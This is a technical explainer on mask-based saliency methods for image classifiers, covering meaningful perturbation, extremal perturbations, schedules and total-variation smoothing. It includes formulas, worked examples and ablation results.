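The blur fill replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian curve, and the curve's standard deviation determines how wide an area the average covers. The mask sets this standard deviation separately for each pixel, up to a maximum σ₀ of 10 pixels, which blurs the image heavily.

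The printed blur formula seems to contain an error. It gives the standard deviation as σ₀·m(u), so a mask value of 1 would blur a pixel the most, whereas in the other two formulas a value of 1 leaves the pixel untouched. The conference version has the same formula as the preprint. Fong and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that low mask values mark where deletion occurs, and the 2019 method uses σ·(1 − m(u)), where σ is the maximum blur. The consistent reading is therefore σ₀·(1 − m(u)), which gives no blur at m = 1, a standard deviation of 5 at m = 0.5 and one of 10 at m = 0.

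### The deletion and preservation objectives

Let f_c be the softmax probability of class c. The deletion game looks for the mask that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The expression ‖1 − m‖₁ is the sum of 1 − m(u) over all positions, so it measures how much the mask deletes. The weight λ is the price of deleting one full unit. The preservation game charges for what the mask keeps and rewards a high score, so it minimises

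λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The choice of λ can change which of two masks has the lower total. Suppose one mask deletes 100 units and lowers the probability to 0.05, while another deletes 300 units and lowers it to 0.02. When λ is 0.0001, the totals are 0.06 and 0.05, so the larger mask is better. When λ is 0.0002, they are 0.07 and 0.08, so the smaller mask is better.

Fong and Vedaldi judged by eye that the deletion game gave better maps than the preservation game. They reasoned that an image always contains some evidence for the class that can be deleted, but that when an image is difficult and its score starts low, raising the score without introducing artefacts may be hard. A few of the preservation masks were also unstable.

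### The full objective

Used on their own, these objectives attract masks that exploit quirks of the network, so Fong and Vedaldi added three devices: a penalty on differences within the mask, a low-resolution mask and random jitter. The full deletion objective is to minimise

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M)) ].

The first term, weighted by λ₁, penalises deletion. It is called a sparsity penalty because it keeps the deleted region small.

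The second term is the total-variation penalty, with weight λ₂. The symbol ∇m(u) stands for the horizontal and vertical differences between the mask value at u and its neighbours. The penalty raises the size of each difference to the power β and adds up the results. With β = 1, this is total variation in the usual sense, and only the total height of a transition matters. Higher powers make abrupt transitions more expensive than gradual ones. The table shows the cost of moving from 0 to 1 along a single row of the mask:

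| Transition from 0 to 1 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Fong and Vedaldi used β = 3 by default, which makes a transition over four steps 16 times cheaper than a single jump.

The third term contains the class score and the other two devices. The search adjusts a small mask m of 28 by 28 cells. An enlarged copy, M, edits the image:

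M(v) = Σ_u g(v/s − u)·m(u)

In this formula, v is a pixel of the full image, u is a cell of the small mask, s is the enlargement factor of 8, and g is a Gaussian weight that falls with distance. Each pixel's mask value is therefore a weighted combination of nearby cells. The objective in the main paper mistakenly uses m instead of M inside the score, and the supplementary materials correct this.

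Here τ is a small random shift, x₀(· − τ) is the image moved by that shift, and E_τ is the average over shifts. This jitter moves the image while the mask stays still, so a mask gets a good result only if it also works when slightly misaligned.

### One iteration, step by step

The default settings apply to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The search runs for 300 steps of Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The learning rate is 0.1, λ₁ is 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ is 10⁻². One step proceeds as follows:

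1. Enlarge the 28×28 mask to 224×224 and blur it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
2. Draw a random shift of 0 to 3 pixels and displace the image relative to the mask.
3. Blur each pixel of the image by the amount that the enlarged mask specifies.
4. Run the network on the edited image and read off the softmax probability of the chosen class.
5. Back-propagate from this probability to the edited image, then through the blur and the enlargement to the 784 cells of the small mask.
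6. Add the derivatives of the two penalties, let Adam update the cells, and clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

Because the search minimises the objective, it lowers a cell's mask value, deleting more, when the combined derivative is positive. Consider a cell with the value 0.6 whose neighbours are also at 0.6, so that the total-variation penalty contributes nothing. Suppose the derivative of the class probability with respect to this cell is 0.003. The deletion penalty contributes −0.0001, because raising the mask value means deleting less. The sum is 0.0029, so the search lowers the cell. If the probability's derivative were only 0.00005, the sum would be −0.00005 and the cell would move back towards 1. The deletion penalty thus acts as a threshold that reverses deletions when they lower the class probability too little.

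Adam makes the size of the first step almost independent of the size of the derivative. In this example, both cells would initially move in opposite directions by about 0.1, the learning rate. Later steps also depend on how consistent the derivatives have been.

The search also needs a starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi tried random values and masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1, but starting with a mask that already suppressed the score worked best. They blurred a disc at the centre of the image, increased its radius in steps of 5 pixels up to 175, and used the smallest disc that achieved at least 99% of the drop in score produced by blurring the whole image. If no disc did, the search started with the whole image blurred. They softened the disc's edge before reducing it to the mask's resolution. The search then mainly has to shrink and reshape a blurred region that already suppresses the score.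 Because gradient descent is a local search, the starting disc can influence which of several possible regions the search finds.

In one example, a photograph of a flute, the final mask lowered the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

### Why the penalty weights are hard to interpret

The objective adds up a probability, a count of deleted cells and a sum of cubed differences. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that these quantities share no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

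The relative sizes of the penalties are hard to judge from their default coefficients, 10⁻⁴ for area and 10⁻² for jumps between cells. For a block of 10 by 10 fully deleted cells surrounded by fully kept ones, the area penalty is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The block's border contains 40 jumps from 0 to 1, which add a penalty of 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, about five times the 0.078 for deleting the entire image. Spreading each jump over four cells reduces the border penalty to about 0.025, ignoring the corners.

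The weights also depend on the resolution of the mask and the type of score. Fong and Vedaldi applied the same method to the internal layers of VGG-16, where the mask has one cell for each position in the layer. They used λ₁ = 0.00005 for a layer of 112 by 112 positions and a value 200 times as large, 0.01, for one of 7 by 7. The penalty is a sum over cells, so a mask with fewer cells needs a larger weight. Replacing the probability with the logit would also change the balance between the score and the penalties, because a logit can fall by 20 or more, whereas a probability can fall by at most 1.

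People tune the weights to the task. When Fong and Vedaldi wanted masks that covered objects more completely and had sharper outlines, they raised λ₁ to 0.001, lowered β to 2 and minimised the summed probabilities of the network's top five classes. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) showed some 2017 masks that missed the object entirely or looked speckled. They thought the trade-off between the penalties was probably part of the cause, but they had run the 2017 and 2019 methods on different networks, which weakens the comparison.

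### Fixing the area instead of pricing it

Extremal perturbations replace the price of deletion with a fixed budget. The user chooses a fraction a of the image, such as 10%, and the search looks for the mask of that size that preserves the class score best:

m_a = the mask m that maximises f(m ⊗ x), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a·|Ω| and m ∈ 𝓜.

Here x is the image, m ⊗ x is the image after the mask m has blurred it, |Ω| is the number of pixels, and 𝓜 is a fixed set of smooth masks. The score f is now the logit. The objective contains only this score, so the user no longer has to weigh it against area and smoothness.

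Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version, which minimises f((1 − m) ⊗ x), and a hybrid, which maximises f(m ⊗ x) − f((1 − m) ⊗ x). In all three versions, a high mask value marks an important pixel. The deletion version blurs those pixels, so its masks have the opposite meaning to the 2017 deletion masks, in which a low value marks an important pixel.

The method applies the blur efficiently by preparing a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image and interpolating between them. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the public implementation of the method, uses eight copies with standard deviations from 20 pixels down to 0. At a mask value of 0.5, a pixel becomes the average of its values in the copies with standard deviations of about 11.4 and 8.6 pixels. A mask value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, according to the code's documentation.

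### The area loss

Gradient descent cannot directly enforce a rule such as "exactly 10% of the pixels are on". Fong and colleagues solved this by sorting. They arrange all the mask values from smallest to largest and compare the result with a reference vector r_a, which has zeros in the first (1 − a)·|Ω| places and ones in the rest. The area loss is the sum of squared gaps:

R_a(m) = ‖vecsort(m) − r_a‖².

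Take a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40%. The reference vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the two largest mask values have a target of 1 and the other three have a target of 0:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Place in sorted order | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
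| Derivative of the loss | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The loss is 0.31, and its derivatives push pixels 1 and 3 towards 1 and the others towards 0. Fong and colleagues explain that back-propagation works through the sorting step because the backward pass returns each derivative to the pixel its value came from.

The area loss also discourages partly kept pixels. A mask with the value 0.4 everywhere sums to 2, which is 40% of five, so it would satisfy a rule that constrained only the sum. But its area loss is 1.2, almost four times that of the mask in the table.

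Shuffling the mask's pixels does not change the area loss, so the class score determines which pixels end up in the top fraction. If the score raises the mask value of pixel 5 above that of pixel 3, the two pixels swap targets.

The search maximises f(m ⊗ x) − λR_a(m), so it again includes a weight λ. Fong and colleagues argue that this does not bring back the old problem, because they make λ as large as numerical precision allows. The mask then meets the area target almost exactly, and the exact value of λ has little effect. They start with λ = 300 and double it one third and two thirds of the way through the search. Facebook's code instead multiplies λ by 1.0035 at every step, which raises it from 300 to about 4,900 over the default 800 steps. The code also averages the squared gaps, whereas the formula sums them. For the mask in the table, this average is 0.062, so the initial penalty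 would be 18.6 points, which is comparable to a typical logit.

### Max-convolution and its lemma

To restrict the search to smooth masks, Fong and colleagues optimise a smaller auxiliary mask m̄ and build the full mask from it. Ordinary convolution would smooth the mask by replacing each value with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a kernel k that falls with distance. But this averaging would reduce a single cell set to 1 to a lower value, while the area loss pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

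Max-convolution replaces the average with a maximum:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v).

Each cell v spreads a bump around itself, with the shape of the kernel and the height m̄(v), and the final mask at u takes the height of the tallest bump there. The table compares the two operations for a kernel that is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one cell away and 0 beyond that:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
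|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary mask m̄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ordinary convolution | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Max-convolution | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Fong and colleagues state two properties of max-convolution in a lemma. If the kernel equals 1 at its centre, the final mask is never below the auxiliary mask, so a cell set to 1 stays at 1. If the kernel changes by at most K per unit of distance, so does the final mask. In the example, K is 0.5 per cell, and neighbouring values in the last row differ by at most 0.5.

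The first property holds because the maximum at u includes the term k(0)·m̄(u) = m̄(u), so m(u) is at least m̄(u). For the second, take two positions u and u′ with m(u) ≥ m(u′), and let v be the cell whose bump is tallest at u, so that m(u) = k(u − v)·m̄(v). The maximum at u′ also includes the bump from v, so m(u′) is at least k(u′ − v)·m̄(v). The difference m(u) − m(u′) is therefore at most m̄(v) times the difference between k(u − v) and k(u′ − v). Since m̄(v) is at most 1, this cannot exceed K times the distance between u and u′. This limit holds for every mask the search can produce, regardless of the class score.

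An exact maximum is awkward for gradient descent because, like max-pooling, it sends the whole derivative to a single cell. Fong and colleagues instead use a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which each value z has a weight proportional to exp(z/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the largest value dominates, and they set 1/T to about 20. For two values of 0.50 and 0.45, the weights are then 73% and 27%, so both cells receive a derivative, but the result is about 0.487, slightly below the true maximum.

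The kernel formula also appears to contain a misprint. The paper describes the kernel's profile as flat in the centre and then decaying, but the printed formula, exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4) at distance z, grows with distance. It reaches about 2.7 at z = 3 and 55 at z = 5, while the lemma requires values between 0 and 1. With a minus sign in the exponent, the values are 0.37 and 0.02, which fits the description. The conference version by Fong and colleagues also lacks the minus sign, but Facebook's code includes it and uses somewhat different constants, giving exp(−2·max{0, z − 0.5}²).

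In the code, z is the distance in pixels divided by 21. Neighbouring cells of the auxiliary mask are 7 pixels apart, which gives 32 by 32 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The kernel's steepest slope is about 0.058 per pixel, so by the lemma a mask needs more than 17 pixels to go from 0 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because the code uses the smooth maximum and cuts the kernel off about four cells from its centre.

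The area loss conflicts slightly with the smoothness of the masks, because it penalises values between 0 and 1, and a smooth mask must have such values along its borders. Fong and colleagues point out that penalising these border values has the useful side effect of favouring compact regions with short borders.

### Sweeping over areas

The search gives the best mask it can find for one chosen area, but not the area that the classifier needs. Fong and colleagues therefore repeat it for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 steps of gradient descent for each. Every search starts from a mask that keeps everything. They then select the smallest sufficient area:

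a* = min{ a : f(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ f₀ }.

The threshold f₀ is the logit that the masked image must reach, and it is set to the logit of the original image. A mask that keeps only a small region can reach this threshold because blurring the rest also removes evidence against the class. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than the whole image did. In the deletion version, removing about 20% lowered the logit roughly as much as blurring the whole image.

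The supplement by Fong and colleagues includes a gallery of about 60 ImageNet images. The most common value of a* in the gallery was 20%, and about a third of the images needed only 5% or 10%.

Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask can reach the threshold, so a single mask gives information about a whole family of perturbations. This would follow if each search found the best possible mask, but gradient descent does not guarantee that. The claim also covers only masks from the smooth set 𝓜. The six areas are also far apart. If a* is 20%, the 10% mask fell short, but a mask covering 12% might have reached the threshold.

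In a further test, the logit rose as the area grew towards a* for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. The test considers only areas below a*, so if it used the same six areas, an image with an a* of 5% or 10% has no pair to compare and passes automatically. Judging by the gallery, this could apply to about a third of the images.

The two methods differ in most of their settings:

| | Fong and Vedaldi | Extremal perturbations |
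|---|---|---|
| Class score | Softmax probability | Logit |
| Game used by default | Deletion | Preservation |
| Control of size | Penalty, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ | Fixed area, enforced by the area loss |
| Control of smoothness | Penalty with λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3, 28×28 mask, blur | Max-convolution of a small mask |
| Starting mask | Central disc that suppresses the score | Keep everything |
| Search | 300 Adam steps | 1,600 gradient steps per area |
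| Random or alternating changes | Shifts of up to 3 pixels | Mirror image on alternate steps (in the code) |

### From one best mask to a schedule

*Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) reviews two later methods, I-GOS and iGOS++, which still penalise the size of the mask. I-GOS collects the gradients for its search from a series of images between a deleted baseline and the masked image. iGOS++ optimises deletion and preservation together. In extremal perturbations, the user chooses the mask areas instead of a penalty weight, but Singh and Namboodiri object that these areas must suit the sizes of the objects in the dataset.

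Their own method removes both choices by optimising an order in which to reveal the pixels, from most to least important. It assigns every pixel an importance value, which can be any number, and smooths these values with a Gaussian blur followed by a soft version of max-pooling. It then turns the result, m̃, into a series of masks:

m_k = σ(m̃ − t_k), for k = 1, …, K.

Here t_k is a threshold and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three pixels have the importance values 4, 1 and −2. With a threshold of 3, their mask values are 0.73, 0.12 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0, they are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.12. Lowering the threshold reveals more of the image by raising every pixel's mask value, so each larger mask contains all the smaller ones.

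The method sets the thresholds so that the masks grow in equal steps, and recalculates the thresholds as the importance values change. A mask's size is the average of its squared values, so a half-kept pixel counts as a quarter of a pixel. By this measure, the two masks in the example cover 18% and 50% of the three pixels.

Singh and Namboodiri use K = 20 masks, which they apply with the same kind of blur stack as in extremal perturbations. In the preservation version, they maximise the sum of the class logits over all 20 masked images. A pixel with high importance appears in many of the masks, so the sum is largest when the pixels that raise the logit early are ranked first. They don't penalise mask size, because the sum already includes every size. The final attribution map is m̃, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

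Nesting the masks assumes that a region that matters to the classifier on its own still matters when more of the image is visible, which can be false. Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. Region A alone gives a logit of 5, while B or C alone gives 1. B and C together give 10, and either one with A gives 6. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. Extremal perturbations optimise a mask for each area separately, so they could find both answers. A schedule can include at most one of them, because its larger mask must contain the smaller one.

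Singh and Namboodiri tested the schedule on two network architectures and three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the insertion test and its reverse, the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first. The schedule had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on MNIST. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, for example, its insertion score was 0.677, against 0.574 for Guided Backpropagation, the strongest alternative. These tests closely resemble what the schedule optimises, which gave it an advantage. The only other methods scored were gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. They compared the schedule with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only by eye, so the scores do not show that a schedule works better than a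 single optimised mask.

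## Why does a smooth mask come out free of grain?

A mask search computes a new gradient at every step, and back-propagation makes these gradients no less grainy than an ordinary gradient map. The search then removes the grain by summing the pixel derivatives in groups before using them, limiting the shapes the mask can take, and ignoring responses too weak to outweigh the penalty for deletion.

### The derivative with respect to a mask value

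Let x be the image, b the fill and M the full-size mask. At pixel v and colour c, the edited image is

x̃_c(v) = M(v)·x_c(v) + (1 − M(v))·b_c(v).

Raising M(v) slightly changes x̃_c(v) by x_c(v) − b_c(v) times the same amount. By the chain rule, the derivative of the class score f is therefore

q(v) = ∂f/∂M(v) = Σ_c ∂f/∂x̃_c(v) · (x_c(v) − b_c(v)).

We can define a pixel's contribution as its gradient multiplied by its difference from the fill. In a linear model, this equals the fall in the score when the search deletes the pixel.

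If the fill is a blurred copy of the image, the contribution is close to zero wherever the image is flat. In a grey-scale photograph of a pole against the sky, a sky pixel might have a brightness of 0.70 in the image and 0.69 in the blurred copy, so a gradient of 5 gives a contribution of only 0.05. A pixel on the dark pole might have a brightness of 0.20 in the image and 0.55 in the copy, so a gradient of −5 gives 1.75. A gradient map of absolute values would show the two pixels as equally bright. Fong and Vedaldi gradually widened the blur instead of blending the image with a fixed copy, but the result for flat areas is the same, because blurring a flat area hardly changes it.

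Multiplying by x − b can also turn an alternating gradient into smooth evidence. The next table shows four pixels of a striped texture and two classifiers. The gradient of classifier A follows the stripes, as it would if the network had learned to detect them, while the gradient of classifier B does not:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
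| Blurred copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient, classifier A | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution, classifier A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Gradient, classifier B | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution, classifier B | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

For classifier A, the gradient alternates in the same pattern as the image, so all four contributions are positive and equal. This smoothness comes from the classifier's behaviour, since the calculation includes no constraint on the mask.

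Real contributions are rarely this tidy. Integrated Gradients includes a similar multiplication, and its maps are still diffuse. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) found many false positives in these maps where pixels were much lighter or darker than the baseline image. Multiplying by x − b therefore reduces grain in flat areas but leaves plenty in textured ones.

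### A coarse mask is a low-pass filter

Most of the smoothing comes from the mask's low resolution. We can write the enlargement of Fong and Vedaldi's small mask m as M(v) = Σ_u a(v, u)·m(u), where a(v, u) is the weight of cell u at pixel v. Applying the chain rule again gives

∂f/∂m(u) = Σ_v a(v, u)·q(v).

Each cell receives a weighted sum of the contributions of the pixels beneath it. The weights are fixed, so this step is a blur, which is a low-pass filter. It keeps contributions that have the same sign across a cell and cancels those that alternate in sign.

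Enlarging the mask from 28 by 28 cells to the size of the image smooths it a second time. A row of 28 cells can hold at most 14 cycles, while a row of 224 pixels can hold 112. The mask therefore cannot reproduce the pixel-to-pixel pattern in the score's response, however strong that response is.

An example with two cells of eight pixels each shows how the sums change the picture. Assume that the score is linear and that the cells do not overlap:

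| | Contributions of the eight pixels | Sum | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3, −1, 4, −2, 3, 0, 4, −3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Cell 2 | 2, −3, 1, −1, 3, −2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

A map of the absolute contributions shows both cells, with cell 2 about two-thirds as bright as cell 1. Suppose the search adds a penalty of 2 points for each cell it deletes. It deletes cell 1, because that lowers the score by 8, but keeps cell 2, because deleting it would lower the score by only 1. The finished mask is blank over cell 2 and uniform over cell 1.

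If the search can instead delete single pixels at the same penalty of 0.25 points per pixel, it deletes every pixel that contributes more than 0.25 points, which means four scattered pixels in each cell. This lowers the score by 21 points, whereas deleting both cells completely lowers it by only 9. Because speckles lower the score more, a search with enough freedom will produce a speckled mask, so optimisation by itself does not remove grain.

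### Averaging real gradient noise

Suppose each pixel's contribution includes independent random noise with the same standard deviation. Averaging over n pixels then makes the noise √n times smaller. On a 224-by-224 image, each cell of a 28-by-28 mask covers 8 by 8 pixels, so averaging over these 64 pixels shrinks the noise eightfold. Evidence with the same sign throughout the cell keeps its full size.

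Gradient noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, because they pass through the same filters and pooling windows. If the noise at every pair of pixels in the 64-pixel cell has a correlation of ρ, the noise in the average is √((1 + 63ρ)/64) times the noise at one pixel. For ρ = 0.1, averaging leaves about 0.34 of the noise at one pixel, and even an infinitely large cell would leave 0.32.

Structured noise can also cancel more completely than random noise. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) describes checkerboard artefacts in the gradients of convolutional networks and measures how much three remedies lower the total variation of the resulting maps. A regular checkerboard of contributions puts 32 positive and 32 negative values in each cell, which sum to exactly zero.

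Coarser patterns can survive the summing within mask cells. In a layer with 14 by 14 positions, each position corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of the image, an area that contains four mask cells. A fluctuation that starts in such a layer can affect all four cells in the same way, so summing within each cell cannot remove it. A coarse mask can therefore still contain errors, but they look like blobs.

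### What the other parts of the procedure do

Low resolution removes variation within a cell, and the total-variation penalty discourages variation between cells. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses squared differences between neighbouring cells. With this penalty, a row of 28 cells that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 scores 27 × 0.2² = 1.08, about 29 times the 0.037 for a row that rises evenly from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept).

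The penalty can also remove specks and fill holes that the classifier's response alone would have left in place. With Fong and Vedaldi's default weight of 0.01, an isolated deleted cell has four jumps around it and adds 0.04 to the objective. Deleting it therefore lowers the objective only if the class probability falls by more than 0.04. If a kept cell is surrounded by deleted ones, deleting it too lowers the penalty by 0.04, so the objective falls even if the probability rises by 0.03. Both calculations assume that every cell is either fully kept or fully deleted.

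**Sparsity and clipping.** The sparsity penalty sets a threshold on the strength of a response, regardless of its spatial frequency. Together with clipping, this threshold leaves background cells at exactly 1. A gradient map has no such threshold and gives a value to every pixel with a non-zero derivative. Clipping also flattens the inside of the region, because cells that lower the score by 8 and by 30 can both end at 0. Without a limit on resolution or variation, however, a sparsity penalty only reduces the number of specks, and some remain, like the eight scattered pixels in the two-cell example.

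Jitter reduces grain by shifting the image at random during the search. Suppose the contributions along a row repeat the pattern 3, −1, 4, −2. A pixel-level mask with a fixed position can delete the 3s and 4s and keep the rest. If the image moves by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels with equal probability, the average contribution is 1 at every point of the mask, so alternating has no advantage. Jitter matters most for fine masks, since a 28-by-28 mask can barely follow such small details. It is less effective against patterns tied to the network's grid, such as the alternation from striding, because they stay in place when the image moves.

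A gradient map measures the slope of the classifier's score at one image, whereas a mask search evaluates the classifier at hundreds of edited images. These edits are finite deletions, so rapid ripples in the score matter much less. In the earlier example, the layer's derivative swings between −9 and 11, but reducing the input from 1 to 0 changes the output by about 1. Averaging over steps also reduces the effect of the ripples. Qi and colleagues' method, I-GOS, usually averages 20 gradients at every step, each from an image with different random noise.

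More steps do not guarantee a smoother mask, though. They average out fluctuations that differ from step to step but accumulate any consistent advantage, even one caused by a quirk of the network.

### Masks with weak constraints

If the constraints cause the smoothness, weakening them should bring back fine detail. Fong and Vedaldi showed two failures of this kind, both from searches that lowered the probabilities of GoogLeNet's top five classes.

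With both penalty weights set to a tenth of their default values, the search produced a mask with highly structured swirls along the rim of a cup in a photograph. The network no longer recognised the cup in the edited image, although most of the cup was still there. Such a mask is an artefact because it changes the class score by adding an unusual pattern rather than by removing the evidence.

The other photograph contained a pole, and the search produced sharp, unnatural patterns in the sky beside it without deleting the pole. Both penalties had their default weights, so a weak total-variation penalty was not the cause. The fill was a constant colour, and Fong and Vedaldi noted that constant and noise fills create artefacts more easily than blur because they can produce sharp colour contrasts.

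The formula for q(v) explains why the search could paint visible shapes onto the sky when the fill was constant. With a blurred fill, which leaves the sky almost unchanged, the sky pixel in the earlier example had a contribution of 0.05. With a constant fill of 0.45, the same gradient of 5 gives a contribution of 5 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 1.25.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, tested this on a larger scale with the preservation game. For a photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints kept pixels that formed the outline of a barn that was not in the original image. They measured such artefacts with a "hallucination score", which is the number of edge pixels that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. On 500 ImageNet images,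 unconstrained masks scored extremely high, while the smooth masks of extremal perturbations scored close to zero.

Smooth masks score low partly by definition, because a mask that changes only gradually can hardly create a sharp edge, whether or not it highlights the right region. The high score for unconstrained masks is more informative, because the search could have produced a smooth mask but did not. Kolek and colleagues also developed a method that avoids false edges without requiring the mask to be smooth.

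*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) describes the same problem for a method that optimises a sequence of masks. Averaging over several masks helps, because faithful patterns tend to recur across masks while adversarial ones differ. But without a separate constraint on regularity, the adversarial contributions dominate and the result looks like noise. Unconstrained masks can be as grainy as gradient maps, even though they are optimised over finite deletions.

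### Ablations of resolution and total variation

Ablations, which remove or weaken one part of a method at a time, give a better idea of what each constraint does. Qi and colleagues tested I-GOS on VGG19 with masks of two resolutions, using 5,000 ImageNet images for their evaluation. They removed either the total-variation penalty or the random noise that they add to the image during the search:

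| | Deletion, 224×224 (lower is better) | Insertion, 224×224 (higher is better) | Deletion, 28×28 (lower is better) | Insertion, 28×28 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Removing total variation slightly improved the deletion score at both resolutions, as expected, because a less constrained search can lower the class score further. The insertion score fell by 29% for the fine mask but by only 9% for the coarse one. Qi and colleagues interpret a low insertion score as a sign of an adversarial mask. If a mask lowers the class score through a quirk of the network, the network should not be able to recognise the object from the deleted pixels alone.

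Noise also made a large difference at 224 by 224 and very little at 28 by 28. Qi and colleagues' explanation was that low resolution already avoids adversarial masks. In their example of a daddy longlegs, the fine mask made without noise may have lowered the score just by breaking each thin leg, whereas the one made with noise covered the legs completely. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) likewise reports that adversarial masks are easier to find at higher resolutions, and calls this one of the main obstacles to producing finer masks.

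Comparisons of insertion scores between the two resolutions are less reliable. Qi and colleagues point out that with a coarse mask, the insertion test reveals larger pieces of the image at each step, which gives the network more context and raises the score. The comparisons at a fixed resolution do not have this problem.

### Can a mask justify the wrong label?

People usually call a pattern an artefact because it looks unnatural to them, so a smoothness penalty justified by appearances might hide something real. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* and suggested a test that does not depend on how masks look. The test is whether a search can also find a convincing mask for a label that the classifier rejects.

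A method is complete if it finds good masks for labels that the classifier accepts, and sound if it fails to find them for labels that the classifier rejects. To measure both, Gupta and colleagues ran an insertion test with a grey fill for each label and averaged the label's probability over all amounts of the image revealed. Completeness is this average divided by the probability for the full image, and soundness is the inverse ratio, with both capped at 1. They report the worst result over the labels for each measure, using small thresholds so that negligible probabilities do not dominate.

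In one photograph, the classifier gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. With a weak total-variation penalty, the mask for this label reached an average probability of 0.29, so its soundness was about 0.44. With a penalty ten times as strong, it reached only 0.15. Results for a ResNet50 on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, show the same trend:

| Mask resolution | Weight of total variation | Completeness | Soundness |
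|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 224×224 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 56×56 | 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Weakening either constraint slightly increased completeness but greatly reduced soundness. Soundness on its own is easy to achieve, because a method that is bad at finding masks will also fail to find them for wrong labels. A random map, for example, scored 0.69 for soundness but only 0.38 for completeness. The result is persuasive because the constraints reduce completeness so little.

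The two-cell example shows why an unconstrained mask can appear to support the wrong label. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The full image gives 9, so the classifier labels it "cat". A mask that keeps only the six negative pixels gives −12, so the classifier labels the masked image "dog". A mask made of whole cells can't produce a "dog" label, because both cells have positive sums.

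Gupta and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers. They shuffled the inputs randomly and allowed only masks that keep one unbroken interval. If the intervals are long enough, with high probability at least one supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs and with 1/γ², where γ is the classifier's margin.

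Shuffling leaves neighbouring inputs with nothing in common, but the intervals in this theorem still help because a long interval is a large sample, whose sum usually has the same sign as the total, and because there are few intervals to choose from. With 16 pixels, a free search can choose from 65,536 masks, but a search over two whole cells can choose from only four. Neither reason requires the intervals to match the shape of an object, so smoothness constraints can make a mask more trustworthy even if the classifier's evidence is not smooth.

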